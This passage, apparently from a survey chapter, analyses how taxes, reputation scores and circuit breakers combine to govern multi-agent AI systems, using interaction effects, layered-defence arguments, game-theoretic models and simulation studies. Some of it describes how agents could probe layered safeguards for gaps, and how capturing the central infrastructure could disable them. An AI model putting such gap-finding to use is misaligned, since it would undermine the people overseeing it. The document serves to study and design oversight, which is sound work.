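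The same limit applies to system-wide halts. If a failure spreads through tools or services that many platforms share, it may continue elsewhere after one platform stops its agents. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought operators together to coordinate a halt across platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.

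## What it means for mechanisms to work better together

A tax that is too low to deter free-riding on its own may deter it when combined with a circuit breaker. But a second mechanism can also add costs without increasing cooperation. To tell these cases apart, a governor needs to compare the mechanisms' combined effect with the effect of each alone.

### The interaction effect

Let W be the average welfare under some combination of levers. The interaction effect of two levers is

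W(both) − W(first) − W(second) + W(neither).

The interaction effect is how much more the second mechanism adds when the first is in use than when it is not. The mechanisms are complements if this effect is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If it is zero, their separate effects add up.

Suppose three agents contribute in the public goods game and the fourth gains 6 by free-riding. A corrective tax of 4 alone reduces this gain to 2, and a circuit breaker alone, with an expected suspension loss of 3, reduces it to 3. The agent still free-rides under either mechanism. With both, it would lose 1 by free-riding, so it contributes. The agent's behaviour changes only when the combined penalties exceed 6.

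Welfare, including tax revenue, is 58 with neither mechanism, with the tax alone, and with the circuit breaker alone. The circuit breaker alone doesn't change welfare because the group's total is the same whether the fourth agent is free-riding or suspended. With both mechanisms, welfare is 64. The interaction effect is therefore 64 − 58 − 58 + 58 = 6, which is the entire gain.

If the tax is already 7, it deters the agent on its own, and the breaker adds only false suspensions. Wrongly suspending a contributor lowers that round's total by 6, so if this happens in one round out of ten, the average loss is 0.6 per round. The table includes this loss.

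| Tax | Expected suspension loss | W(neither) | W(tax) | W(breaker) | W(both) | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 58 | 58 | 57.4 | 63.4 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 58 | 64 | 57.4 | 63.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 58 | 64 | 63.4 | 63.4 | −6 |

The same two mechanisms can thus be complements or substitutes, depending on how the governor sets them. The change is abrupt because only one agent is deciding. Suppose instead that there were many agents, with gains from defecting spread evenly between 0 and 10. A tax of 4 would deter 40 per cent of them and an expected suspension loss of 3 would deter 30 per cent. Together they would deter 70 per cent, so the interaction effect on the share of cooperators would be zero.

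The governor cannot decide whether to use both levers from the sign of the interaction effect alone. If two levers each lower welfare by 5 on their own but by only 7 together, they are complements with an interaction effect of 3, yet the governor should use neither. In the last row of the table, the levers are substitutes. Using both is much better than using neither, but using the tax alone is even better.

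### Why changing one lever at a time is not enough

If a researcher starts with no mechanisms and tries each one separately, the tax and the circuit breaker both look useless. In the first row of the table, welfare stays at 58 with the tax and falls to 57.4 with the breaker.

Another researcher starts with both levers and removes one at a time. The loss is 6 without the tax and 5.4 without the breaker, so each looks responsible for the whole gain. In the last row, removing either lever alone causes no loss. A governor that concludes it needs neither and removes both will lose 5.4.

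Each of these experiments leaves out one of the four combinations, and the interaction effect depends on all four. In an agricultural example from the lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a researcher who varies only one factor at a time will never find out if manure helps some types of corn more than others. In *Work Smarter, Not Harder*, Sanchez (2005) makes the same argument to people who build simulations.

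A factorial design runs every combination of the levers' settings. Three levers that are either on or off have eight combinations, and running them all also shows whether the interaction between two levers changes when the third is on. With five settings per lever, there are 125 combinations. *Let's practice what we preach* (2021) recommends fractional factorial designs, which run only some of the combinations, to save computation when a simulation has many factors. With only three levers, however, skipping combinations can hide interactions between them. For example, if an experiment runs each lever alone and then all three together, the researcher cannot separate the effect of the tax from the interaction between reputation and the breaker.

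Interaction effects also take more runs to measure than simple differences, because all four averages contain random error. If welfare varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, ten runs of each combination give the interaction effect a standard error of 3.2. An effect of 6 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### How the mechanisms affect one another

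Reputation can supply the evidence that taxes and suspensions need. In the earlier example, raising the detection rate from 10 to 25 per cent allows suspension to deter free-riding. It also means that the tax on each unit the governor notices an agent withholding must exceed only 2.4, instead of 6. However, if the governor relies on the reputation record for everything, a single false complaint can cause an honest agent to be fined, suspended and avoided by future partners.

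Taxes can in turn weaken reputation, because a transaction tax reduces the number of trades from which agents build their scores. With a decay factor of 0.95, an honest agent that earns one point per epoch can reach a score of 20. If the tax leads it to trade only every second epoch, its score levels off at about 10. A platform that requires a score of 15 would then exclude this agent for trading too little.

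A corrective tax does not necessarily reduce honest trade, but it makes good records less informative. Agents that cooperate only because of the tax build the same records as agents that would cooperate anyway. If the governor later lowers the tax, partners cannot tell from these records which agents will start to defect.

A suspended agent cannot repair its record. Under the running average described earlier, an agent with a score of 0.48 could raise it to 0.53 by cooperating once. But if the governor excludes every agent below 0.5, this agent never gets the chance, and a suspension meant to last five rounds becomes permanent. The governor could instead let returning agents make a few small trades before it applies the threshold again.

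The penalties can also overlap. In the donation game, an agent earns nothing if every partner refuses to help it or if it is suspended. The threat of suspension therefore adds no deterrence for an agent that already expects every partner to refuse. Adding up the losses each mechanism would cause alone can overstate how much they deter together.

### The argument for layers

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes using many mechanisms at once. The paper considers the possibility that general intelligence will first emerge from a network of specialised AI agents that delegate tasks to one another. It proposes confining such agents to a controlled market with four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Taxes, reputation and circuit breakers belong to the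 first layer. One proposed tax is a fee for adding text to a shared database that rises the more the text repeats what is already there.

The case for layers has three premises:

- Each layer sometimes fails, so no single one is enough.
- The layers fail independently, or nearly so.
- The layers do not weaken one another.

Tomašev and colleagues state the first premise and make their conclusion conditional on failures being "largely uncorrelated". The third is implicit.

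Layering is appealing because the miss rates of independent layers multiply. If three layers each miss 20 per cent of harmful cases and fail independently, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of them. If all three rely on the same faulty score, they miss the same cases, and the joint miss rate stays at 20 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same product rule, also assuming independence, and criticizes the practice of recommending layers without calculating how much each contributes.

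Layers can be useful without being complements. In the example, the first independent layer stops 80 per cent of harmful cases and the second stops only another 16 per cent, so they are substitutes. The product rule assumes that any one layer is enough to stop a harmful act. This assumption fits the removal of harmful agents better than it fits deterrence, where penalties of 4 and 3 can together deter an act that neither would deter alone.

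Even a small shared weakness can more than triple the rate at which all three layers miss the same case. Suppose each layer misses 20 per cent of cases. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same case 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all use a score that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, which all three then miss, and their other failures are independent, the joint miss rate is 2.6 per cent. Adding a fourth layer that also misses 20 per cent and uses the same score lowers this rate only to 2.1 per cent. A fourth layer that misses half of all cases, but has nothing in common with the others, lowers it to 1.3 per cent.

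*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about methods for making AI systems safe. If ten methods each have a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The paper therefore recommends favouring research on methods with different weaknesses, often even over more reliable methods that share weaknesses. It compares seven methods across seven ways of failing and tentatively finds that many of the failures are shared.

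Separately built safeguards can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a test by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The paper also cites a study of twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. These results concern software, but a governor that uses similar language models to assess taxes, rate conduct and trigger suspensions could have the same problem.

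Several features of the proposed market would make its mechanisms fail together. A circuit breaker could respond to unusual activity by raising transaction costs, and a breach of trust could lead the governor to revoke an agent's credentials and freeze its deposit. One wrong judgement about an agent could therefore trigger several penalties. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that anyone who takes control of the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

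More honest agents are wrongly penalised when the layers' errors are independent. If three layers each wrongly penalise 5 per cent of honest agents, 14 per cent face at least one penalty, compared with 5 per cent when the layers all make the same errors. A governor could require two layers to agree before it suspends anyone, but it would then miss more offenders.

Agents can also search for the gaps. If 0.8 per cent of all possible harmful acts pass through every layer, an agent that picks one at random will rarely succeed, but an agent that learns which acts pass can repeat them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) illustrates layering with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works perfectly alone. A virus evolves, but unlike an agent, it does not study the defences and plan around them. Like Reid and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding thresholds from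 agents, and they also recommend changing them.

### When one form of punishment weakens another

Two effective punishments can deter less together than one of them alone. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive this by comparing community enforcement, in which agents withdraw cooperation after a defection, with specialised enforcement, in which designated enforcers punish the defector.

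In the simplest version of their model, k producers interact repeatedly with one enforcer. A producer gives up x to provide a benefit of f(x) to each of the other producers and to the enforcer. The enforcer can then give up y to impose a loss of g(y) on a producer. Because the enforcer loses y by punishing, it punishes only if doing so preserves the benefits it expects from future cooperation.

Under specialised enforcement, the enforcer punishes a defector once and everyone then goes back to cooperating. If the enforcer fails to punish, all cooperation ends. The highest levels of cooperation and punishment that this can sustain satisfy

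x = g(y) and y = kf(x) × δ / (1 − δ).

In the first equation, what a producer saves by defecting equals its punishment. In the second, the cost of punishing equals what the enforcer would lose if cooperation ended.

Now suppose that the other producers also withdraw some cooperation after a defection, and that the defector and the enforcer each lose 2 as a result. The enforcer is then willing to spend 2 less on punishment. If each unit it spends inflicts a loss of 3, punishment falls by 6 and the withdrawn cooperation makes up only 2 of that, so deterrence weakens by 4. If each unit inflicts a loss of only 0.5, punishment falls by 1 and the defector still loses 2 from the withdrawn cooperation, so deterrence improves by 1.

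If each additional unit the enforcer spends inflicts at least one unit of loss at every level of punishment (g′(y) ≥ 1), specialised enforcement of producers should replace community enforcement. If enforcement is less effective, the two should work together. When someone defects, producers then reduce their cooperation for one round while the defector makes amends by continuing to cooperate.

Each figure in the table is the highest level of cooperation that a group of two producers and an enforcer can sustain, calculated from the paper's equations with f(x) = 100√x and δ = 0.1.

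| Loss inflicted per unit the enforcer spends | Enforcer alone | Enforcer plus full withdrawal for one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 123 | 260 |
| 1 | 494 | 494 |
| 2 | 1,975 | 1,186 |

If the third member were a producer instead of an enforcer, grim trigger would sustain a level of 400. The group is therefore better off without an enforcer that inflicts only 0.5 per unit.

This result depends on the enforcer's incentives. It would apply to a human moderator, or to a monitor paid from a tax on trade, because a boycott that reduces trade also reduces the monitor's reason to act. An automatic circuit breaker suspends agents without a reward, so withdrawing cooperation does not weaken it in this way, but someone must still have a reason to maintain it.

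The general result can fail when enforcers are poorly informed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky construct a case in which producers know more about past offences than enforcers do. After a third offence in a row, the other producer stops cooperating, but the enforcer still punishes because it doesn't know that cooperation is about to end. This combination sustains more cooperation than the enforcer alone, though the gain is negligible (493.830 compared with 493.827).

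Specialised enforcement is also less vulnerable to accidents. A single mistake can end cooperation if everyone stops cooperating after any defection, but when an enforcer punishes first, cooperation ends only if a producer errs and the enforcer then fails to respond. If each independently makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the risk falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

### What no combination of mechanisms can achieve

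Adding mechanisms does not help if none of them can respond to the harmful conduct. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) consider two firms whose AI agents develop software together. A contract can penalise an agent that contributes nothing, but not one that contributes careless work if nobody can verify effort.

The paper divides the possible states of the world into cells to describe what a mechanism can respond to. A mechanism can apply different rules to different cells, but not to different states within a cell. A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains. The central theorem makes the stronger assumption that, under every available mechanism, there is a positive probability of a state in which no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium among self-interested agents. Average welfare must then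 fall short of the maximum by at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from a suboptimal outcome.

The theorem follows almost directly from that assumption, so its importance depends on when the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it does in two situations relevant to taxes, reputation and circuit breakers.

When a defection leaves the same verifiable record as cooperation, any tax, score or suspension based on that record treats both alike. The agent then keeps its full gain from defecting, with one mechanism or all three.

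Penalties also have a limit. If an agent gains 6 by free-riding and all penalties combined can reduce its payoff by at most 5, it will free-ride under every combination the governor can choose.

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that such gaps in contracts are avoidable if parties can predict their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, because a mechanism based on payoffs can then replace a contract that describes every event. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed the commitment assumption. They also accept that their theorem does not apply where contracts can cover everything, or where payments are unlimited and can depend on the right outcome.

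The paper proposes to close the gap with prosocial agents, which maximise their own payoff plus λ times the welfare of the whole group. In the public goods game, free-riding raises an agent's payoff by 6 but lowers the group's total by 6, so an agent with λ above 1 contributes without any penalty. The paper proves that a sufficiently high λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium. The proof requires agents to know enough to identify the best outcome, even where a mechanism cannot verify it. It also requires that no agent can raise the group's total by deviating, and that no agent gains from a deviation that leaves the total unchanged.

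Huang and colleagues tested the idea on five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. In one set of games, players in a prisoner's dilemma also chose between high and low effort, and contracts could not cover this second choice. The models played without a contract, with a contract that nobody enforced, or with one that a program enforced. The table shows how often they reached the highest total payoff, averaged over the five models.

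| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

When effort was hidden and the contract was enforced, agents told to be prosocial did about 60 percentage points better than agents told to be selfish. Without hidden effort, the difference was only 16 points and not statistically significant, which supports the claim that hidden effort limits what contracts can achieve. But agents given neither instruction reached the best total nearly 90 per cent of the time once they had a contract, even an unenforced one, so the large gap applies to agents told to be selfish.

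The paper calls contracts and prosociality complements when contracts are incomplete, but by the definition used here they were substitutes in this experiment. The interaction effect (the score with both, minus the score with an enforced contract alone, minus the score with prosociality alone, plus the score with neither) is 99.9 − 38.9 − 99.5 + 0 = −38.5 points. Contracts added almost nothing once agents were instructed to maximise the group's total. Because that total was also what the experiment measured, the result is weak evidence about agents that care only partly about others.

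A tax and an agent's partial concern for others could be complements. An agent with λ = 0.5 still gains 3 by free-riding after counting the group's loss. A tax of 4 would deter this agent but not a selfish one, and without the tax, the agent's concern for others would not be enough to deter it.

In a second set of experiments, the models fished from a shared pond over several months. Prosocial instructions raised the total catch and kept the fish stock alive for about four months longer on average. Enforced contracts did not raise the catch, partly because the agents set limits far below what the pond could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which a contract was inefficient. Even under enforced limits, selfish agents tried to take too much in 28 per cent of rounds.

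Prosocial agents are vulnerable to selfish ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause a collapse while earning more than the others. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code before cooperating. Where that is impossible, a group of prosocial agents still needs records to identify selfish members and a way to deter or exclude them.

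## Combinations tested on evolving and learning agents

Agents that learn from rewards must discover whether punishing defectors or keeping a good record increases their rewards. Dasgupta and Musolesi studied this in populations of five reinforcement learners that could punish one another and, in some conditions, choose their partners by reputation. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes. Each agent received or chose a partner at the start of an episode and played ten rounds with it. After each round, agents decided whether to punish.

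Under direct punishment, an agent can punish its partner. Under third-party punishment, two agents outside the game each decide whether to punish one of its players. The researchers tested each form alone and both together, with random partners and with partner selection, and ran each of these six conditions 20 times.

### Paying agents to punish

Each agent used separate neural networks for choosing a partner, playing the game and punishing. These were deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. When the action earns a reward r and leads to situation s′, the agent updates its estimate:

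Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, has the same role as δ. The maximum is the estimated value of the best next action. Agents usually take the action with the highest estimate but sometimes act at random to discover alternatives.

Punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a bounty, which the researchers set at 7 or 12.

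| Act | Punisher's net reward | Target's loss | Change in total reward | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, bounty of 7 | −3 | 3 | −6 | +2 |
| Punishing a defector, bounty of 12 | +2 | 3 | −1 | +2 |
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | 3 | −13 | −3 |

An agent's reputation also rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. Every agent's score was public and accurate.

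With the lower bounty, an agent that punished a defector lost 3 but improved its reputation, which could attract better partners. No population learned to accept this loss for the sake of reputation, so agents stopped punishing and all six conditions ended in defection. The design made the benefit hard to discover, because the network that controlled punishment received only the players' last moves as input, and agents got new partners only in the next episode.

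With the higher bounty, all six conditions led to cooperation. A good reputation therefore could not replace paying the punishers, and somebody has to fund that payment. Fines could not cover it here, since a defector lost only 3 while its punisher received 12. The study's total reward includes the bounties but not their cost to whoever pays them. If that cost is included, punishing a defector lowers the total by 13 instead of 1.

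### Why partner selection helped direct punishment

Partner selection raised final cooperation under direct punishment. Agents learned to choose cooperators in nearly all cases and to favour agents that had punished defectors. An agent chosen by all four others plays 50 rounds per episode instead of 10. This gives it more chances to gain from cooperation and collect bounties, so good conduct becomes more valuable.

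Partner selection also made cooperation steadier. With random partners, punishment became rarer as cooperation spread, and some agents went back to free-riding until punishment increased again. These cycles did not appear with partner selection, probably because defectors still lost partners even when few agents punished.

However, an agent could not refuse a partner that chose it, so a defector could pick a cooperator and exploit it for ten rounds. About 10 per cent of agents kept defecting under direct punishment with partner selection. Letting agents refuse partners, or suspending defectors automatically, might have stopped them, but the study tested neither.

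The experiment does not measure the interaction between partner selection and punishment, because no condition had partner selection alone. Dasgupta and Musolesi cite earlier work in which similar learners cooperated once they could choose partners based on each partner's most recent action. If partner selection alone would have been enough for cooperation here too, the two mechanisms could be substitutes, even though adding partner selection to direct punishment helped.

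### More cooperation but less reward

Third-party punishment produced slightly more cooperation than direct punishment, and did so earlier. The two forms together produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But total reward was highest under direct punishment with partner selection, closely followed by direct punishment alone, and lowest when agents could punish in both ways.

Unjust punishment, meaning the punishment of cooperators, explains much of this difference. The five agents make up five pairs, so each form of punishment involves ten decisions per round. If one decision in twenty leads to unjust punishment, the population loses an average of 6.5 per round with one form and 13 with both. The second form therefore has to produce considerable extra cooperation to offset the added loss.

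The paper concludes that the two forms work better in tandem, and cooperation did rise faster and end higher with both. But their interaction effect on final cooperation was strongly negative. They were substitutes, since either form alone could produce most of the cooperation. In a separate test without punishment or partner selection, all agents ended up defecting, which gives a baseline of 0. If each form alone brings cooperation to roughly 90 per cent and both together bring it to at most 100, the interaction effect is no higher than 100 − 90 − 90 + 0 = −80 percentage points.

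The comparison between direct and third-party punishment is also imperfect, because agents could see their own and their partner's reputation while playing in the conditions with third-party punishment but not under direct punishment alone. The conditions differed because the researchers gave each form of punishment the information that had worked best in trials.

### When agents punished cooperators

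Each punishment reduces its target's reward by 3. If a defector faces punishment with probability p and a cooperator with probability r, punishment reduces the defector's expected reward by 3(p − r) more than the cooperator's. If agents punish at random, p and r are equal, so punishment reduces rewards without deterring defection.

With direct punishment, unjust punishment was widespread at first. After about 140 episodes, agents started to learn that punishing defectors was profitable, and by about episode 265 they punished only defectors. Cooperation then rose rapidly around episode 350. As defectors became rarer, so did punishment, and the remaining defectors had too little pressure to change.

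Third-party punishment followed nearly the opposite course. Early punishments more often fell on defectors, so cooperation spread quickly, but some unjust punishment remained at the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that agents no longer saw enough defectors to learn to punish justly. The shortage of defectors could explain why agents were slow to learn to punish them, but it doesn't fully explain why agents kept punishing cooperators, even though they lost 10 each time. Random exploration alone cannot explain this either, since direct punishers had the same exploration settings and stopped punishing cooperators.

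The paper also raises the concern that agents competing for partners might punish rivals to damage their standing. The simulation tests this only to a limited extent, because punishing a cooperator lowered the punisher's reputation and left the target's unchanged. Agents would have a stronger incentive to punish unjustly on a platform where complaints lower the target's score.

Defection spread considerably under both forms of punishment when agents saw reputations while deciding whether to punish. The researchers infer that agents should punish current actions instead of past behaviour. If agents punish a reformed defector for its old record, it has less reason to keep cooperating. Reputation was more useful for choosing partners and, under third-party punishment, for deciding whether to cooperate.

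Reputation scores based only on how agents punished others produced the most cooperation for the first 500 episodes, but much less by the end. Scores based on both how agents played and how they punished did best in the long run. Populations of up to 30 agents behaved much like those of five. All of these tests assumed that reputations were accurate and free.

### Police and gossip in a phone network

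*An Agent-based Simulation Approach to Comparative Analysis of Enforcement Mechanisms* (Balke, De Vos and Padget, 2013) describes a simulation in which information and enforcement both consume resources. The agents are mobile phones that need the same file. Nearby phones can save energy by each downloading only part of it and sharing the parts over a short-range connection. But sending a part drains the battery, so a phone gains by receiving the others' parts and withholding its own.

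Some agents always shared and others never did. Only the "utility agents" adapted, by weighing the energy they would save by defecting against their past fines or rejections. They did not learn over generations or through neural networks. The researchers varied the mix of the three types, used populations of 200, 400 and 800 agents, and gave each agent an average of 10 or 20 neighbours. They ran each of 468 combinations of settings 50 times and compared three mechanisms:

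- Police agents joined groups, shared their part, and fined any defector they found three times what it had gained.
- With image information, agents remembered who had cheated them and never cooperated with those agents again.
- With reputation information, agents also asked their neighbours about potential partners they had not met.

Police agents reduced average energy use the most, even though their own consumption counted towards the total. Image information also reduced it, but reputation information raised it above its level with no enforcement.

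Reputation used energy because agents had to send and receive messages. In populations with many honest agents, these messages protected cooperation that would have occurred anyway. The information was also unreliable, because malicious agents gave everyone else a bad report and agents believed sources they did not know. Utility agents did not answer requests, because answering used energy. In a population with equal numbers of honest and malicious agents, about half of the reports would therefore come from malicious ones. False reports led agents to avoid good partners, so they had less direct experience to correct the reports.

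Populations with 1, 2 or 3 per cent police used significantly less energy than those with 5 per cent. The additional police caught more defectors but did not significantly reduce defection, so their energy was largely wasted.

This is somewhat surprising because police would rarely be present. If an agent shares with ten others and 1 per cent of agents are police, its chance of meeting at least one is about 10 per cent. The expected fine is then about 0.29 times the gain from defecting, too little to deter an agent that knows the odds. With 5 per cent police, the expected fine rises to 1.2 times the gain. Since utility agents estimated the risk from their own history, a few early fines may have deterred them more than the true odds justified.

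Balke and colleagues tested each mechanism separately and left combinations to future work, so their data cannot show whether police and reputation help each other. But their reputation mechanism already combined gossip with image information, which comes from personal experience. Adding the gossip made the result worse because the energy used to send messages outweighed the benefit of the extra information. Balke and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on measuring energy. On a platform where messages use almost no energy, most of this penalty would disappear, but false reports would still be a problem.

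### Adding punishment to reciprocity

Even well-aimed punishment adds little if the loss from a bad record is already enough to deter defection. In the donation game with c = 1, b = 2 and δ = 0.9, it is enough once partners know an agent's record at least 56 per cent of the time. If punishing takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, each punishment then lowers their combined payoff by 4 without increasing cooperation.

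If partners know the record only 40 per cent of the time, an agent that saves 1 by defecting expects to lose only 0.72. Adding a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 3 raises the expected loss to 1.02, just enough to deter defection. Punishment and reciprocity are therefore complements here. But if defectors can punish cooperators, so that cooperators face the same 10 per cent risk, the penalty adds no deterrence. The governor could prevent this by letting agents punish only those with a worse record than their own, provided the records are accurate.

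### Reputation thresholds in evolving populations

*The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment* (2024) simulates a population that evolves by imitation on a network whose links determine who plays with whom. Defection is punished in groups with low reputations but tolerated in groups with high ones. Cooperation was substantially higher when a high reputation threshold was combined with strict punishment.

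In the four-agent public goods game with a fine of 8, a free-rider gains 6 in a tolerated group but loses 2 in a punished one. Agents therefore have a reason to cooperate until their group's reputation passes the threshold and to free-ride afterwards. If free-riding then lowers the group's reputation, punishment resumes. A higher threshold keeps groups under punishment for longer, which should raise cooperation.

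Such a threshold can improve enforcement only if there is some punishment to switch on, so the two are complements almost by construction. This does not show that tolerance is useful. As the threshold rises, more groups face punishment, until the rule punishes defection everywhere. Testing whether reputation helps to target punishment would require comparing the threshold rule with universal punishment at the same total cost.

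Reputation can also determine which game agents play. *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition* (2025) sorts agents into high and low reputation and uses both partners' categories to select their game. A good reputation gives agents access to more valuable opportunities. Limiting access this way is a milder sanction than suspension, because agents with low reputations can still interact and rebuild their records.

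The model adjusts its threshold to the population's average reputation, so an agent's standing depends on everyone else's. This can penalise a nearly perfect agent in a good population or reward a bad agent in a worse one. Suppose the threshold equals the average. If nine agents score 10 and one scores 9, the average is 9.9 and the last agent counts as having a low reputation. If nine score −10 and one scores −9, the last agent counts as having a high one. Pairs can also move between games at random, so that agents with low reputations are not permanently excluded from the better game.

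Taxes can also be combined with sanctions in an evolving population. In the model of mercenary punishment described earlier, the tax would not increase cooperation without punishers to receive it, so nearly all of the gain in cooperation comes from combining the two.

### A road fee that worked better without a ban

A charge and an automatic restriction may act on the same behaviour, so that using both adds little to using one. Adelt, Weyer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Simulation of the Governance of Complex Systems (SimCo)* with simulated travellers in a road network based on a medium-sized German city. The travellers chose among cars, bicycles and public transport according to how much they valued speed, cost, comfort and the environment.

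An operator monitored traffic and pollution on each road. Under "soft control", it raised the fee for cars in steps when either reached 60 per cent of its limit, and lowered the fee afterwards. Under "strong control", it temporarily banned cars from the road at 80 per cent. The fee resembles a corrective tax because it rises where cars do more harm. The ban resembles a circuit breaker, although it blocks an action instead of suspending an agent.

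Adelt and colleagues ran all four combinations, so their results show the interaction effect. The table gives usage as a percentage of all usage, and road capacity and emissions as percentages of their limits.

| Measure | Neither | Fee | Ban | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car use | 62.45 | 37.48 | 52.08 | 38.95 | 11.84 |
| Bicycle use | 31.61 | 46.05 | 41.44 | 49.94 | −5.94 |
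| Public transport use | 5.94 | 16.47 | 6.47 | 11.10 | −5.90 |
| Road capacity used | 21.36 | 15.79 | 19.13 | 16.37 | 2.81 |
| Long-term emissions | 33.28 | 24.66 | 28.92 | 24.65 | 4.35 |

The fee reduced car use by 25 percentage points and the ban by 10, but together they reduced it by only 23.5. The two policies were substitutes on every measure, with positive interaction effects on car use, capacity and emissions that made the combined reduction smaller than the sum of the separate ones. The combination did best on cycling, but its advantage on long-term emissions was negligible.

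The printed control rule helps explain the overlap. The fee starts to rise at 60 per cent, so it probably keeps many roads from reaching 80 per cent, where the ban begins. On roads that do reach 80 per cent, where the fee would have risen most, the combined rule bans cars and stops raising the fee until the ban ends.

This matters because the fee worked largely by removing agents. Travellers that kept driving despite high fees ran out of money and left the simulation, and a new agent with the properties of a randomly chosen survivor replaced each one. After about 1,000 steps, roughly a simulated week, this process rapidly changed the population. A driver facing a ban could switch to other transport until the ban ended, then return to the car. By replacing some fee increases with bans, the combined rule probably let more of the committed drivers survive.

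The conclusion that soft control works best therefore depends on what happens to agents that cannot pay. The results cover traffic and emissions, not welfare, and exclude the losses of agents that left. Adelt and colleagues warn that this could make the policy hard to accept. A fee that deterred drivers without bankrupting them might reduce traffic and emissions less. A combined rule that kept raising the fee during a ban might do better than the one they tested.

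### When a mechanism depends on the population

The effect of rewards can also depend on who interacts with whom. *Interplay between cooperation-enhancing mechanisms in evolutionary games with tag-mediated interactions* (Hadzibeganovic, Stauffer and Han, 2018) simulated a reproducing population whose members carry visible markers, or tags, which conditional cooperators can use to decide whom to help. Cooperation also earned a reward whose size depended on the number of cooperative acts within a set period, the reward frame.

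Unconditional cooperation spread when reward frames were short, whether the population had few or many kinds of tag. When frames were long, a population with many kinds of tag cycled between conditional and unconditional strategies, but one with few did not.

The effect of diversity may come from how conditional cooperators treat strangers. If partners meet at random and agents help only those that share their tag, they help half of the time when there are two equally common tags, but only a tenth of the time when there are ten. So a rule that produces almost general cooperation in a uniform population leads to many refusals in a diverse one.

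In diverse populations, defections were more common when agents had regular local connections than in a "small-world" network, where some links are rewired to distant agents. One possible reason is that the rewired links break up local boundaries where groups with different tags repeatedly defect against each other. In less diverse populations, the number of defections was similar in both networks. Diversity and network structure therefore interact, but this pattern alone does not show how strongly.

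These combinations had mixed effects, which creates a problem for a governor that tests a reward in one population and then uses it in another. The reward may leave defection unchanged in the trial but coincide with much more defection when agents become more diverse or their connections change.

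## SWARM: all three mechanisms in one simulation

SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation framework. It includes a transaction tax, reputation decay, a circuit breaker and random audits, and a researcher can switch on any of them in the same population. Aiersilan and Savitt varied each mechanism on its own and compared whole scenarios with several switched on at once, but they did not report the combinations that would show how the mechanisms affect one another.

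### From signals to a payoff

Each interaction in SWARM produces four signals: progress on the task, the amount of rework, the number of rejections by a verifier, and engagement. The program combines them into a score v̂, with a default weight of 0.4 on task progress and 0.2 on each of the others. It then converts the score into p, the estimated probability that the interaction was beneficial:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v̂)).

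A score of zero gives p = 0.5. According to the software's package page, *SWARM* (Savitt, 2026), v̂ lies between −1 and 1, so p can range from 0.12 to 0.88.

Suppose the four signals, each scaled from −1 to 1, are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The score is then 0.32 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.50, and p is 0.73.

The probability determines what the two agents earn. In the baseline scenario, a beneficial interaction gives them a joint surplus of 2 and a harmful one costs them 1, so the expected surplus is 2p − (1 − p), or 1.19 in the example. A harmful interaction also imposes a cost of 2 on the rest of the system, so the expected externality is 2(1 − p), or 0.54.

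The levers then change each agent's payoff. The table assumes that the agents split the surplus equally, and that the agent that proposed the interaction pays the tax and gives the other agent 0.40.

| After each step | Proposer | Partner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the surplus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| Payment of 0.40 to the partner | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Tax of 10% on the payment | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
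| Charge of half the expected harm to each agent | −0.11 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Bonus for a reputation score of 0.5, with a weight of 1 | 0.39 | 1.23 | 1.62 |

With a decay factor λ of 0.95, the bonus falls from 0.50 to 0.475 in the next epoch if the agents do nothing to change their scores. An agent that fails an audit can also receive a penalty.

Aiersilan and Savitt apply the tax to the payment between the agents, as in the table. The project's summary page, *SWARM*, instead describes it as a percentage deducted from payoffs. The difference affects how much revenue the tax raises.

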